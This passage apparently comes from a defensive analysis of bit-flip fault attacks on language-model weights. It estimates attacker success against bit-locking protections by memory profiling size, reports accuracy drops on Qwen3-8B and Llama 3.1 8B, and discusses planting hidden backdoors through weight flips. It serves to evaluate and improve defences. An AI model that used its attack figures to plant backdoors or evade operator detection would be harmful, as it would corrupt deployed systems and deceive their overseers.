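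Each additional flip also requires another weak cell that is in the right position and flips in the right direction. Tol and colleagues list memory chips with about 1 to 109 weak cells per page. On a chip with 1.1 per page, half flipping in each direction, an attacker who has profiled 128 MB has about a 43% chance of finding a match for any one chosen bit. The chance of matching every bit is about 8% for an attack that needs 3 flips and about one in two million for an attack that needs 17.

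Profiling more memory removes most of this advantage. With 1 GB, the same calculation gives the attacker a 97% chance for 3 flips and 82% for 17. Tol and colleagues needed 94 minutes to profile 128 MB, so profiling 1 GB would take about 12 hours. An attacker can also replace an unavailable bit with a similar one, so the true chances are higher than these figures. On this kind of memory, locking mainly forces the attacker to prepare for longer, and an operator who watches for corrected memory errors may notice the attack during that time.

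Locking can also make the attack easier to detect from the model's answers. When Guo and colleagues attacked the BF16 version of Qwen3-8B with the output layer locked, the model scored 0.48 on a reading-comprehension test and 65% on mathematics questions, compared with 0.74 and 85% after an attack on the unlocked model. An operator who regularly runs a fixed set of test questions would probably notice such a drop. The lock made much less difference in INT8, where the reading score was 0.73 instead of 0.71 and mathematics accuracy was 77% instead of 85%.

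Tol and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with a training method that pushes a network's weights into two clusters. With 112 flips, an attacker could get a backdoor that worked 43.4% of the time while accuracy stayed at 89.7%, or one that worked 98.5% of the time while accuracy fell to 9.9%. This kind of defence makes a hidden backdoor much harder to plant, but it does not stop someone who wants to wreck the model. A test should therefore record the model's ordinary accuracy after each attack as well as the number of flips.

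None of these benefits applies if a single flip can still break the model after locking. This happened in Llama 3.1 8B when Guo and colleagues excluded one vulnerable matrix from their search. Most of the fatal bits they then found were in the corresponding matrix of the previous layer, which suggests that a defender should lock whole matrices and their neighbours instead of individual bits. If new searches keep finding single fatal flips as the locked set grows, protecting the top bits of every weight is probably a better use of the same storage.
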